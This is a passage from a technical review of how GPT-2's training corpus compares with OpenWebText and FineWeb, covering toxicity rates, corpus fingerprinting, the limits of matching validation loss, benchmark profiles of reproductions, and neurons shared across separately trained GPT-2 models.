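At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, about 3%, were linked from subreddits that Reddit banned or quarantined (put behind restricted access). At least 63,000 of these documents are also in WebText, including 40,000 linked from r/The_Donald and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's blocklist failed, because Reddit may have acted against a subreddit after OpenAI collected its links, and users may have posted the same links in other subreddits.

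The difference in toxicity between the corpora may have little effect on a model's output. Gehman and colleagues had several models continue sentence openings, 25 times each. GPT-2 small produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic openings, and CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model whose training data included OpenWebText, did so for 50%. However, the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the corpora.

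Elazar and colleagues reported a much higher rate for OpenWebText, 16.47%, which was the highest of their ten corpora. This figure can't be compared with Gehman and colleagues' 2.1%. It comes from a different classifier, trained on text from Wikipedia and Twitter, which Elazar and colleagues ran on each sentence separately. They counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged even one sentence. Under that rule, a classifier that wrongly flags one sentence in 200 would mark 14% of harmless 30-sentence documents as toxic:

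1 − 0.995³⁰ = 0.14

Document length also affects comparisons within the study. Only 5.75% of C4's documents were flagged, but its median document has 227 tokens, and OpenWebText's is 2.8 times as long. If C4's documents were that much longer and had the same chance of a flag per token, the expected rate would be 1 − (1 − 0.0575)^2.8, or about 15%. Length alone could therefore account for most of the difference between the two corpora.

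### Subjects and vocabulary

No published study seems to compare FineWeb directly with OpenWebText or WebText by subject, date or domain. The nearest evidence on vocabulary comes from Elazar and colleagues, who compared the 1,000 most common words in each corpus they studied. They found that OpenWebText was close to C4 and other corpora made from Common Crawl. FineWeb is also made from Common Crawl, so its most common words are probably similar to OpenWebText's. Larger differences are more likely in rarer words and in which words occur together.

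FineWeb's builders studied some of those combinations in a sample of about 10 billion tokens. "Man" appeared far more often than "woman", and "christian" far more often than the other religious terms they tested. They then looked for words especially characteristic of documents mentioning each group. Several religious terms were associated with online dating, as in "jewish singles". The associations in FineWeb-Edu had more to do with history and health, such as "man" with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy".

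Because of associations like these, a direction that researchers label "Jewish" in a model trained on FineWeb might partly represent the language of dating sites. That seems less likely in a model trained on OpenWebText, where news sites are prominent, but checking would require repeating the analysis on that corpus.

### Telling corpora apart

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) tested whether a classifier could identify which corpus a single passage came from. It used seven corpora made from Common Crawl, including FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu but not WebText or OpenWebText.

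Their most detailed test compared FineWeb with C4. They fine-tuned a language model with 160 million parameters to tell which corpus a passage came from, using 160 million tokens from each. On 8,192 new passages from each corpus, it was right about 88% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers studied examples from both corpora and then sorted 50 passages from each. They averaged 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

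To find out what the classifier relied on, Mansour and Heckel altered the passages and retrained it. For some versions, they had the language model GPT-4o-mini rewrite the text.

| Version of the passages | Accuracy, FineWeb or C4 |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the structure | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten freely, with instructions to avoid line breaks and lists | 66.0% |
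| Original words, with line breaks, list markers and extra spaces removed | 72.4% |
| Word frequencies only, with a simpler method | 63.5% |

The exact wording matters surprisingly little, since accuracy stayed above 83% after GPT-4o-mini had reworked every sentence. Layout matters more, and removing it from the original text lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. Part of the layout difference probably arises because C4's punctuation rule deletes most headings and many list items, and FineWeb's builders did not adopt that rule. But accuracy without any layout was 72%, well above chance, so vocabulary and subject matter must also contribute.

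FineWeb probably differs more from OpenWebText than from C4, because its builders chose pages differently from OpenWebText's and over a longer period. A classifier could probably separate FineWeb from OpenWebText at least as well as from C4. But high accuracy wouldn't show that models trained on the two corpora learn mostly different features, because a few reliable cues, such as paragraph breaks, may be enough to tell the corpora apart.

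Mansour and Heckel measured the effect on language models more directly. For each of the seven corpora, they trained a 160-million-parameter model on 3.2 billion tokens. They trained one more on an equal mixture of all seven, also totaling 3.2 billion tokens. They then calculated each model's perplexity on new text from every corpus. The table gives some of their results. DCLM is short for DCLM-Baseline, a corpus that its makers filtered with a machine-learning classifier.

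| Test text | Trained on C4 | FineWeb | RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 43.5 | 41.2 | 32.8 |
| FineWeb | 39.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 45.1 | 41.4 | 34.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 46.1 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 51.9 | 46.2 | 37.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 31.4 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 23.7 | 28.9 | 26.4 |
| DCLM | 54.8 | 53.1 | 45.4 | 57.2 | 32.3 | 33.4 |

These figures are best compared within a row, because some text is easier for every model. Even the model trained on FineWeb has lower perplexity on FineWeb-Edu's text than on FineWeb's. In each row, the model trained on the matching corpus has the lowest perplexity.

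On FineWeb text, the C4 model's loss is 0.13 nats higher than the FineWeb model's, calculated as the log of the ratio of their perplexities, ln(39.2/34.4). This extra loss on text from another corpus is the domain gap. The gap is 0.27 nats for the FineWeb-Edu model, even though every FineWeb-Edu page also comes from FineWeb. For the RefinedWeb model it is only 0.02 nats, which could be chance because there was only one model per corpus.

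The FineWeb model's gap on DCLM text is much larger, at 0.50 nats. According to Mansour and Heckel, the software that extracted DCLM's text very often puts blank lines between sentences, which makes its passages easy to recognise. The mixture model was trained on only about 460 million tokens of DCLM text but came within 0.03 nats of the model trained on DCLM alone, so much of the 0.50-nat gap seems to come from conventions that a model can learn quickly. OpenWebText and FineWeb probably mark paragraphs differently too, so part of any gap between models trained on them may also come from such conventions.

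A corpus also leaves recognisable traces in the text that a model generates. Mansour and Heckel took three published models, trained on RefinedWeb, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu respectively, and generated 8,192 passages with each from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.15% of these passages to the right corpus, compared with 89.76% for real text. The classifier must therefore have recognised characteristics that the models had picked up from their data.

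### OpenAI's released sample of WebText

Researchers could run several of these tests on GPT-2's own corpus, using the sample of 250,000 WebText documents that OpenAI released in 2019. For each of the four GPT-2 models, OpenAI also released 250,000 unrestricted samples of generated text and another 250,000 for which the model chose only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Some file names are misleading. Those for the small model use an older label, 117M, although it has 124 million parameters. The file of WebText documents marked "train" is for training detectors of machine-written text, and its contents come from WebText's test set, like the rest of the sample.

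OpenAI's baseline detectors distinguished the restricted samples from WebText with accuracy in the mid-90s. For the unrestricted samples, accuracy ranged from the mid-70s to the high 80s, depending on the model's size. GPT-2's unrestricted output is evidently similar to WebText but still distinguishable from it.

The sample is large enough to repeat Mansour and Heckel's experiment with WebText and OpenWebText. At up to 1,024 tokens per document, it holds at most 256 million tokens, and the original experiment used 160 million per corpus. The OpenWebText documents would need the same length limit, because otherwise the classifier could learn to recognise long documents. Accuracy close to 50% would be good evidence that the two corpora are interchangeable for many purposes. If accuracy was high, researchers could run the classifier on GPT-2's unrestricted samples to see whether the model had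 learned the differences.

Other questions would need only a search or new scores. Researchers could search OpenWebText for the sample's documents with a similarity threshold below 0.9, to learn how many pages Gehman and colleagues' method missed. They could also run Perspective API on the sample and read the documents that score high on every label. With 250,000 documents, the standard error on a rate of 4.3% is only about 0.04 percentage points.

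The sample could help explain the dictionary entry that is active only on a stock phrase, which is still unexplained. The sample is about 1/32 the size of WebText. If OpenAI chose the test documents at random and left them whole, a phrase found in 100 training documents would have about a 96% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, and a phrase found in only ten would have about a 27% chance.

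Footers come at the end of a page, so the sample is missing those of long documents, whether OpenAI shortened the documents or left them out. A footer that never appears in the sample could therefore still appear thousands of times in the training text.

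## What matching GPT-2's loss does and does not show

People who reproduce GPT-2 usually check their work by comparing their model's loss with that of OpenAI's weights. The comparison is quick, but loss depends on the text it is measured on as well as on the model, and it averages over many predictions.

### Loss, entropy and divergence

At any point in a text, several tokens could come next. Let p(t) be the probability that token t follows in text of that kind, and q(t) the probability that a model gives it. The model's expected loss at that point has two parts:

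−Σ p(t) ln q(t) = −Σ p(t) ln p(t) + Σ p(t) ln [p(t)/q(t)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text. It does not involve the model, and it is the loss that a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. The same holds for the average over a whole corpus:

loss = entropy of the text + divergence between the text and the model

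Nobody knows the entropy of web text, so we can't tell how much of a loss of 3.0 nats is the model's error. When two models are evaluated on the same text, the entropy cancels, and the difference between their losses is the difference between their divergences from the text's true distribution. The entropy doesn't cancel when the losses come from different corpora, so a model may have a lower loss on legal notices than on poems only because legal notices are more predictable.

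Two models can have the same loss on the same text and still make different predictions. Suppose a test text is half news and half dialogue. Model A gives the correct token a probability of 1/10 throughout the news and 1/40 throughout the dialogue, and model B does the opposite. Both have a loss of (ln 10 + ln 40)/2 = ln 20, or about 3.0. On dialogue alone, A's loss is 3.69 and B's is 2.30.

The models' predictions can also differ on a single token. If "he" and "she" are equally likely to come next, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has the same expected loss as one that gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Each model's divergence from the true distribution is 0.087 nats, but their divergence from each other is 0.339 nats, almost four times as large.

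Researchers could easily measure that last quantity for real models by running the original weights and a reproduction on the same documents and averaging the divergence between their predictions. They wouldn't need to know the entropy of the text. Stanford's five small models would provide a baseline for how much divergence comes from the random seed alone.

### nanoGPT on OpenWebText

Karpathy measured all four of OpenAI's GPT-2 models on OpenWebText to get a baseline for his own run. The table gives the losses listed in *nanoGPT* and the corresponding perplexities.

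| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original small | 124 million | 3.12 | 22.6 |
| Original small, fine-tuned on OpenWebText | 124 million | about 2.85 | 17.3 |
| nanoGPT's reproduction | 124 million | about 2.85 | 17.3 |
| Original medium | 350 million | 2.84 | 17.1 |
| Original large | 774 million | 2.67 | 14.4 |
| Original extra-large | 1,558 million | 2.54 | 12.7 |

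The reproduction's loss is 0.27 nats lower than the original small model's, so its geometric mean probability for the correct token is about 1.3 times as high. Karpathy attributed the difference to a domain gap, since OpenAI had trained on WebText, and argued that the fairer baseline was the original model after fine-tuning on OpenWebText. The fine-tuned original and the reproduction have roughly the same loss.

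The matching loss is good evidence that nanoGPT's training code works. It is weaker evidence about the weights that interpretability researchers study, because the reproduction matches GPT-2 only after those weights are fine-tuned. The released weights have a clearly different loss on the same text, so their predictions must differ from the reproduction's.

Similar loss is not good evidence that two models have learned the same features. For example, the original GPT-2 medium's loss on OpenWebText is within 0.01 nats of the reproduction's, although GPT-2 medium has almost three times as many parameters. The reproduction presumably makes up for its smaller size by having trained on OpenWebText.

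A gap of 0.27 nats is surprisingly large for a corpus built to imitate WebText. Mansour and Heckel's perplexities imply the same gap for a FineWeb-Edu model on FineWeb text. Part of the gap may come from conventions such as paragraph spacing, which a model can learn quickly, and part from differences in subject matter. Extra training could also have lowered the fine-tuned model's loss a little, whatever the corpus, and Karpathy reported only that he had fine-tuned the model "for a while". A record of the loss during fine-tuning would help separate these causes, because a drop within the first few million tokens would point to conventions.

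The original small model had a perplexity of 18.04, or a loss of 2.89 nats, on the WebText test set that Gehman and colleagues used. The reproduction had a similar loss, 2.85, on OpenWebText. This similarity is not evidence that the models are equally good, because each was tested on text from its own corpus and the two corpora may have different entropies.

### The FineWeb target and HellaSwag

The usual target on FineWeb, a loss of 3.28, comes from Karpathy's run in *llm.c*, so it is a reproduction's loss rather than GPT-2's own. Thomas measured a loss of 3.50 for the original small model on 19.7 million tokens of FineWeb. He didn't use the same validation documents as Karpathy, so the difference of 0.22 nats is approximate. But a model that reaches 3.28 is probably better at predicting FineWeb text than the original model.

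Similar losses can mean different things. bardiaegz reports in *gpt2-124m-fineweb* that the original GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.29 on a FineWeb-Edu validation set. bardiaegz's reproduction, trained on 7.3 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, reached 3.08 on the same set. In *gpt2-small-fineweb-edu-10b*, submarat reports a validation loss of 3.31 for a model trained with nearly the same settings on 10 billion tokens from the same FineWeb-Edu sample.

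More training should not have raised the loss by 0.23 nats, so the two people probably used different validation documents or calculated the loss differently. Submarat's 3.31 is close to bardiaegz's 3.29 for the original weights, but neither person found that match in their own measurements. Losses on "FineWeb-Edu" are comparable only if they are calculated on the same documents in the same way.

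Benchmarks avoid some of this trouble because every model is tested on the same text. People who reproduce GPT-2 often use HellaSwag, which gives the opening of a passage and four possible endings. An item counts as correct if the model gives the true ending the highest probability, usually after adjusting for length. suzyahyah (2025), in *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, matched the original weights' HellaSwag accuracy with a model trained on OpenWebText and noted that this also matched Karpathy's llm.c result.

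HellaSwag doesn't separate models of this size very well, because guessing scores 25% and small GPT-2 models score around 30%. Two models that both score 30% may answer different items correctly. Models trained on FineWeb also have an advantage on HellaSwag, because FineWeb's builders chose their filters partly by HellaSwag scores. A model trained on FineWeb that matches GPT-2 on HellaSwag may still do worse on tests that weren't used to choose the filters.

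### Benchmark profiles

Scores on several benchmarks can show differences that a single average hides. Zhang (2026) published results in *gpt2-124m-ckpt* for a model trained on DCLM-Baseline, the classifier-filtered web corpus. The table compares these results with submarat's and bardiaegz's. Each cell gives the reproduction's score first, then the original GPT-2 small's score.

| Benchmark | submarat: FineWeb-Edu, 10 billion tokens | bardiaegz: FineWeb-Edu, 7.3 billion tokens | Zhang: DCLM, 10 billion tokens seen four times |
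|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, accuracy | 43.5% / 39.6% | 45.4% / 43.8% | 40.8% / 39.2% |
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 29.0% / 31.2% | 29.7% / 29.6% | 32.9% / 34.3% |
| PIQA, accuracy | 59.9% / 62.2% | 62.7% / 62.8% | not reported |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 18.8% / 30.9% | 23.2% / 32.6% | not reported |
| WikiText, perplexity (lower is better) | 54.7 / 37.8 | not reported | 34.4 / 25.4 |

Scores from different columns can't safely be compared. The original weights are the same in all three, but their HellaSwag accuracy ranges from 29.6% to 34.3%. That spread is wider than the gap between the reproduction and the original in any column. The evaluators must have used different scoring methods or different sets of items. The original's WikiText perplexity also varies, perhaps because submarat calculated it per word and Zhang per token.

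Within the columns, the FineWeb-Edu models do well on ARC-Easy, which consists of grade-school science questions. This is plausible, since FineWeb-Edu's builders selected pages for their value in teaching that age group. submarat's lead of 3.9 percentage points is about 2.7 times its standard error, counting both models' uncertainty. bardiaegz's lead of 1.6 points could be chance. But the 43.8% that bardiaegz lists for the original GPT-2 is more than four points above the other two measurements, which suggests a different scoring method. Against a score of 39% or 40%, the lead would be clear.

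The same models do much worse than the original GPT-2 on LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of passages from novels. That word usually depends on something well before the final sentence. bardiaegz calculated that the deficit of 9 percentage points was 16 standard errors. Including the uncertainty in the original's score lowers this to about 11, which is still far too large to be due to chance. submarat's deficit is larger, at 12 points.

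bardiaegz attributed the result to FineWeb-Edu's filter, which leaves almost no fiction. submarat gave a similar explanation for both LAMBADA and WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, arguing that the filter under-represents narrative and encyclopedic text relative to WebText. Zhang also attributed the weak WikiText result to the training text.

For WikiText, this is hard to accept as it stands. OpenAI removed Wikipedia from WebText, but FineWeb's builders did not exclude it, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier would presumably favour encyclopedia articles. If anything, the FineWeb-Edu models should have had the advantage.

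The OpenWebText run is further evidence that the corpus alone doesn't explain the shortfall. suzyahyah could not reproduce the original GPT-2's LAMBADA results or WikiText perplexity, even though OpenWebText imitates WebText and has no educational filter. FineWeb-Edu's lack of fiction may well worsen the LAMBADA deficit, but it can't be the only reason reproductions fall short on these tests.

Training length is another possible explanation. The three reproductions in the table saw between 7.3 and 40 billion tokens. OpenAI's total is unknown; bardiaegz guesses about 100 billion, and Thomas roughly estimates 420 billion. A long run would fit OpenAI's later practice, since it trained all its GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison quotes. Testing Stanford's saved checkpoints on LAMBADA would show whether accuracy keeps rising late in training on OpenWebText.

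Other details of training can matter as much. *Addendum* reports an early attempt to replicate the largest GPT-2 with at least as much hardware as OpenAI used. The replica's perplexity was 109.47 on LAMBADA, compared with 8.63 for OpenAI's model, and 43.79 on WikiText2, compared with 18.67. The replica's maker blamed the training set-up and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

A score that combines many benchmarks can hide differences between models, just as an average loss can. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy announced that nanochat had passed the largest GPT-2's score on CORE, a combined score of this kind, after about three hours of training that cost around $73. A model could match GPT-2's CORE score with strong results on science and weak results on fiction.

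### Thomas's instruction-tuning tests

Over a series of posts in 2026, Thomas tested whether models with a low loss also followed instructions well after fine-tuning. He fine-tuned each model on part of Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers, until its validation loss began to rise. Each model then answered 110 new instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored the answers from 0 to 100. He gave GPT-5.5 every model's answer to an instruction at once, in shuffled order, which made the scores within one run more consistent.

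Thomas trained most of his own models on about 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb. The table shows some of his results, with loss measured on held-out FineWeb text. The score columns come from his first three posts on the mystery. The second post corrected a bug, and the third added two models trained for longer.

| Model | FineWeb loss | Score, first post | Score, second post | Score, third post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
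| Original medium | 3.231 | 41.62 | 42.41 | 42.91 |
| 6.4 billion FineWeb tokens | 3.325 | – | – | 18.75 |
| 3.2 billion FineWeb tokens, seen twice | 3.326 | – | – | 18.45 |
| FineWeb, extra attention bias, no dropout | 3.419 | 19.25 | 18.12 | 17.53 |
| FineWeb, no extra bias, no dropout | 3.420 | 14.66 | 20.72 | 20.25 |
| FineWeb, no extra bias, dropout | 3.477 | 12.94 | 16.98 | 16.73 |
| **Original small** | **3.500** | **26.73** | **26.11** | **25.66** |
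| FineWeb, cloud run on eight 40 GB A100s | 3.674 | 20.71 | 19.45 | 19.76 |
| FineWeb, local run | 3.944 | 13.73 | 8.93 | 8.73 |
| FineWeb-Edu, local run | 4.167 | 18.68 | 17.28 | 17.61 |

Several FineWeb models had a lower loss than the original small model but scored 5 to 14 points lower after instruction tuning. A bug in Thomas's code did not explain this. The code should have restored the weights from just before the validation loss rose, but it kept later ones. Fixing the bug and using all the validation examples instead of five batches changed the order of his own models, but the original small model stayed in second place, behind the original medium.

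The original weights' validation loss also began to rise after only two passes through the tuning data, compared with three to seven for Thomas's models. He suggested that pretraining had left OpenAI's weights closer to ones that work well for following instructions. That describes the result well, but it doesn't identify what OpenAI did differently.

Thomas himself noted that the original GPT-2 nearly wins the loss comparison even though FineWeb is unfamiliar text for it and familiar text for his models. The comparison needs the correction that Karpathy made for nanoGPT, when he fine-tuned the original on OpenWebText before comparing losses. If fine-tuning on FineWeb lowered the original's loss by as much, it would fall from 3.50 to about 3.23, below the loss of every small model Thomas trained. The original may simply be the better language model despite its FineWeb loss, and measuring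 that loss again after fine-tuning would show whether it is.

#### How noisy the scores are

In Thomas's experience, GPT-5.5's scores for the same answers vary by a point or two between runs. The small number of instructions adds uncertainty. If every answer received either 0 or 100, an average of 26 over 110 answers would have a standard error of about 4 points. Partial marks reduce that error, and giving all the models the same instructions makes comparisons between them more precise. Still, a difference of 5 points might disappear with a new set of instructions.

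Results also vary between training runs. In an earlier post, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* (2026), Thomas compared two models that started from the same weights and trained on the same data with the same settings. One trained on a single graphics card and the other on eight, which changed how the training examples were combined. Their losses were 3.538 and 3.578, but they scored 18.65 and 11.91 on the instruction test.

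Thomas then repeated the fine-tuning, once with early stopping and twice with a fixed number of passes. The single-card model scored 4.4 to 6.6 points higher each time, so the difference seems to come from the pretrained weights rather than a lucky fine-tuning run. In a second pair of near-identical models, the single-card version usually did worse, so training on one card was not an advantage in itself.

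In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026), Thomas found that two runs with the same seed, on different machines more than a month apart, ended with weights that were identical to the last bit. Measuring how much results vary by chance therefore requires runs with different seeds, or with small changes in the arithmetic like those between training on one GPU and on eight.

In the earlier post, the original small model's score was unstable. At first it averaged 19.00, barely above the 18.65 of Thomas's best model. When Thomas repeated the procedure, the original scored 24.93 and his best model 20.73. The original scored 25.70 with four passes of fine-tuning and 24.87 with seven, while none of his models exceeded 17 in either case.

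The original GPT-2's lead over the best reproduction is therefore uncertain, but that comparison is also biased against the original. Thomas had 14 models of his own in the second post, and the highest of 14 noisy scores is likely to overstate how good that model is. The original scored 12 points above their median score of about 14. It also came second in every ranking across these variations, so it probably is better at this task.

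#### Possible explanations

Model size doesn't account for the result. Thomas's networks have 163 million parameters, compared with the original's 124 million, because their embeddings are untied. The extra parameters should have helped his models. But the architectures differ as a result, and untying might also change what a model learns for a given loss.

To test training length, Thomas trained one model on 6.4 billion different tokens and another on two passes through the usual 3.2 billion. Both ended with a loss of about 3.33, almost 0.1 nats below their closest counterpart and 0.17 below the original small model. Their instruction scores improved by only about a point, which is within the noise. In a second scoring run, they scored 18.45 and 19.45, and the counterpart scored 18.30.

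Before the longer runs, Thomas wrote down a 90% chance that they would improve the loss and a 70% chance that both would beat all his existing models on instructions. Only the first prediction came true, and he considered the experiment inconclusive. If the original did train on some 420 billion tokens, his longer runs reached only about 1.5% of that. They rule out a large improvement from doubling the training, but a sixtyfold increase could still produce one.

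Another difference is dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's activations during training. OpenAI used a rate of 0.1 for GPT-2, according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025). In Thomas's one pair of otherwise similar models with and without dropout, the model with dropout had a higher loss and a lower instruction score. This single comparison is weak evidence against dropout in pretraining as an explanation for the original's success.

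Thomas had been instruction-tuning each model with the same dropout setting as in its pretraining. If he did this for OpenAI's weights too, they were tuned with dropout while his best models were not, and the scores reflect two different tuning procedures. He took this up in his fourth post, after reading that researchers commonly use dropout in fine-tuning to prevent overfitting on small datasets. By then, a growing number of his models had a lower loss than OpenAI's model, but OpenAI's still did better on the instruction test.

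The training text may also affect the instruction score. The FineWeb-Edu model had a much higher loss on FineWeb than the local FineWeb model, 4.17 against 3.94, but its instruction score was about twice as high in the last two tests. The model's high loss partly reflects another domain gap, since FineWeb-Edu has a different mix of subjects from the test text. A version trained on 3 billion more FineWeb-Edu tokens had a slightly lower loss but about the same instruction score. Thomas had only one run of each kind, and his near-identical models show that single runs can mislead.

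### Equal loss under controlled conditions

Researchers need text of known entropy to separate loss from usefulness. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated such text with simple programs and with a language model restricted to 2,000 tokens. This let them calculate the lowest possible loss and train networks until their loss was very close to it. Most of the networks were transformers similar to BERT, which predict a hidden token from the words on both sides of it.

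Liu and colleagues trained two 235-million-parameter networks on sentences that a program generated from a random grammar, with an entropy of 3.196 nats. They trained one normally and gave the other an added objective, intended to make its activations less useful for other tasks without raising its loss. For comparison, they also considered a "lookup table", an imaginary model whose activations are the correct probabilities. They then fitted linear probes to predict parts of each sentence's grammatical structure.

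| Model | Loss | Divergence from the text | Probe accuracy, task A | Probe accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 0.008 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 0.010 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 0 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models have the same architecture and almost the same loss, but probes score about 7 percentage points higher on the normally trained one. The lookup table predicts perfectly and gives the worst probe results. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a network stores a property where a linear probe can find it.

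Nobody trains a GPT-2 reproduction adversarially, so the size of that effect has little bearing on nanoGPT or llm.c. But ordinary choices also affected probe accuracy. It kept rising when Liu and colleagues continued training after the loss had levelled off. At nearly the same loss, larger models scored higher than smaller ones, by 6.9 points on the grammar text and 2.0 points on the text from the language model.

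Their explanation is that training with random batches tends to make the weights drift towards flat regions, where small changes hardly affect the loss. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in each direction of weight space. On a third grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarially trained one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The paper proves this drift under simplifying assumptions, but the evidence linking flatness to probe accuracy is mainly correlations like this one.

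This gives some support to the idea that OpenAI's long training produced better activations than the loss suggests. But the effect appeared in models close to the lowest possible loss on artificial text, and Liu and colleagues noted that getting that close on real, large-scale text was not yet computationally feasible. The loss in Thomas's longer runs was still falling, so those runs did not test the same situation.

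The training corpus has a much more visible effect on real text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 checkpoints from models with different corpora, architectures and settings. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on one text against its loss on another. For models with the same training corpus, the points fell close to a curve of this form:

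L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two texts. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model trained on that corpus could reach on each, and K and κ set the curve's scale and shape. The curve changed with the training corpus but hardly changed with the number of parameters, the context length or the learning rate, which moved a model along it.

Some of their models happen to have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, so they can serve as a real example of the two invented models. All four models in the table had trained on about 8 billion tokens. The Pile mixes web pages with sources such as scientific papers and code. The version used here leaves out its copyrighted parts. The HellaSwag and PIQA columns give the loss on the correct answer, not accuracy.

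| Model and training corpus | FineWeb-Edu | The Pile | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, trained on the Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.23 | 4.14 |
| Mamba, trained on C4 | 3.31 | 4.13 | 2.94 | 3.73 |
| Llama, trained on the Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.26 | 4.18 |
| Llama, trained on C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 2.95 | 3.76 |

The two Mamba models look equal on FineWeb-Edu, where their losses differ by 0.01 nats, but on the Pile the C4 model's loss is 1.38 nats higher. The C4 model still does better on HellaSwag and PIQA. WebText, OpenWebText and FineWeb probably differ less than C4 and the Pile do, so reproductions of GPT-2 should show smaller versions of this pattern. Comparing models on several texts, including some that neither model trained on, would reveal far more than a single validation loss.

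Tied embeddings could complicate such comparisons. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained by FineWeb's builders fell noticeably off the curves of their own models trained on the same corpus. The FineWeb builders' models have tied embeddings, as GPT-2 does, and the others do not. The paper suggests this difference as a possible cause but does not test it. If it is the cause, the relationship between loss and other abilities could differ between Thomas's untied models and the original GPT-2, even with identical training text.

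The table also shows that comparing models' predictions cannot establish whether their internal structures are alike. For each corpus, the Llama and Mamba models have very similar losses in every column, but Llama has attention heads, like GPT-2, whereas Mamba has none and carries information forward in a running state. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the two might still learn similar representations, but leave the question open.

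## How far separately trained GPT-2 models share neurons and features

A difference between the original GPT-2 and a reproduction is evidence about the training text only if it is larger than the seed baseline, which is the difference that changing the random seed produces by itself. If two models trained on OpenWebText with different seeds shared 4% of their neurons, a 4% match between OpenAI's GPT-2 and an OpenWebText model would not be evidence that the corpus mattered.

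### Neurons in Stanford's five models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured the seed baseline for Stanford's small and medium models, meaning how far neurons match between models that differ only in random seed. Their appendix lists OpenWebText as the training data for both sizes, as does Stanford CRFM. They compared these models only with one another, not with OpenAI's.

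A neuron here is one of the intermediate values inside an MLP. Each MLP in GPT-2 small expands the 768-number vector to 3,072 values, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers, and GPT-2 medium has 98,304.

Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile's test set and recorded how strongly each neuron activated at each token. For every neuron in model a, they found the neuron in each of the other four models whose activations had the highest correlation with its own.

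With tens of thousands of candidates, some fairly high correlations will occur by chance. As a control, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. Every "neuron" in the rotated layer is a random mixture of real ones. The mixtures carry about the same information as the real neurons, so a neuron that matches real neurons no better than mixtures has no specific counterpart. The excess correlation of neuron i is

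excess(i) = (1/4) Σₘ [maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxₖ ρ(i, k)]

where m runs over the four other models, j over the real neurons of model m, and k over the mixtures. Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four models have correlations of 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75, and its best matches among the mixtures average 0.25. Its excess correlation is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the figure was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled.

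| Model | Training corpus | Neurons | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford small | OpenWebText | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| Stanford medium | OpenWebText | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160m | The Pile | 36,864 | 1.26% |

(The paper also gives a count of 1,253 for the medium model, which would be 1.27%.)

Pythia-160m, from a family of open models trained on the Pile, has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models may have a smaller share, but size can't explain this difference. The two models differ in corpus, dropout and how they represent position, and any of these could be responsible. The seed baseline evidently varies between training set-ups, so 4.16% isn't a safe estimate of what two FineWeb models would share.

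Numerical problems may also have affected the Stanford figures. After fixing the overflows in attention, Stanford CRFM warned that many of its runs might still have "structural flaws". In some runs, the multiplier that keeps small gradients from vanishing in 16-bit arithmetic had settled at a noticeably lower value than in others. Five runs without this problem might have shared more neurons.

The matches were at least consistent across models. The similarity of a neuron's best match differed between the most and least similar models by an average of 0.049 for all neurons in the medium model, and 0.105 for the universal ones. A neuron with a close counterpart in one model therefore usually has one in all of them, generally at a similar depth.

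### What the shared neurons do

Most universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. To find out what that thing was, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test measured how much of a neuron's variance disappeared once the tokens were split by a label, such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun". The main families were:

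- Unigram neurons, the most common, which activate on one word or part of a word. Most are in the first two layers.
- Alphabet neurons, which activate on a single letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. The medium model has universal ones for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons, which activate if, for example, the token before contained a comma.
- Position neurons, which depend on how far into the text a token is.
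- Syntax neurons, for properties such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic neurons, for subjects or kinds of text. Examples include medical writing, text in languages other than English, and places in Canada, Japan or Latin America.

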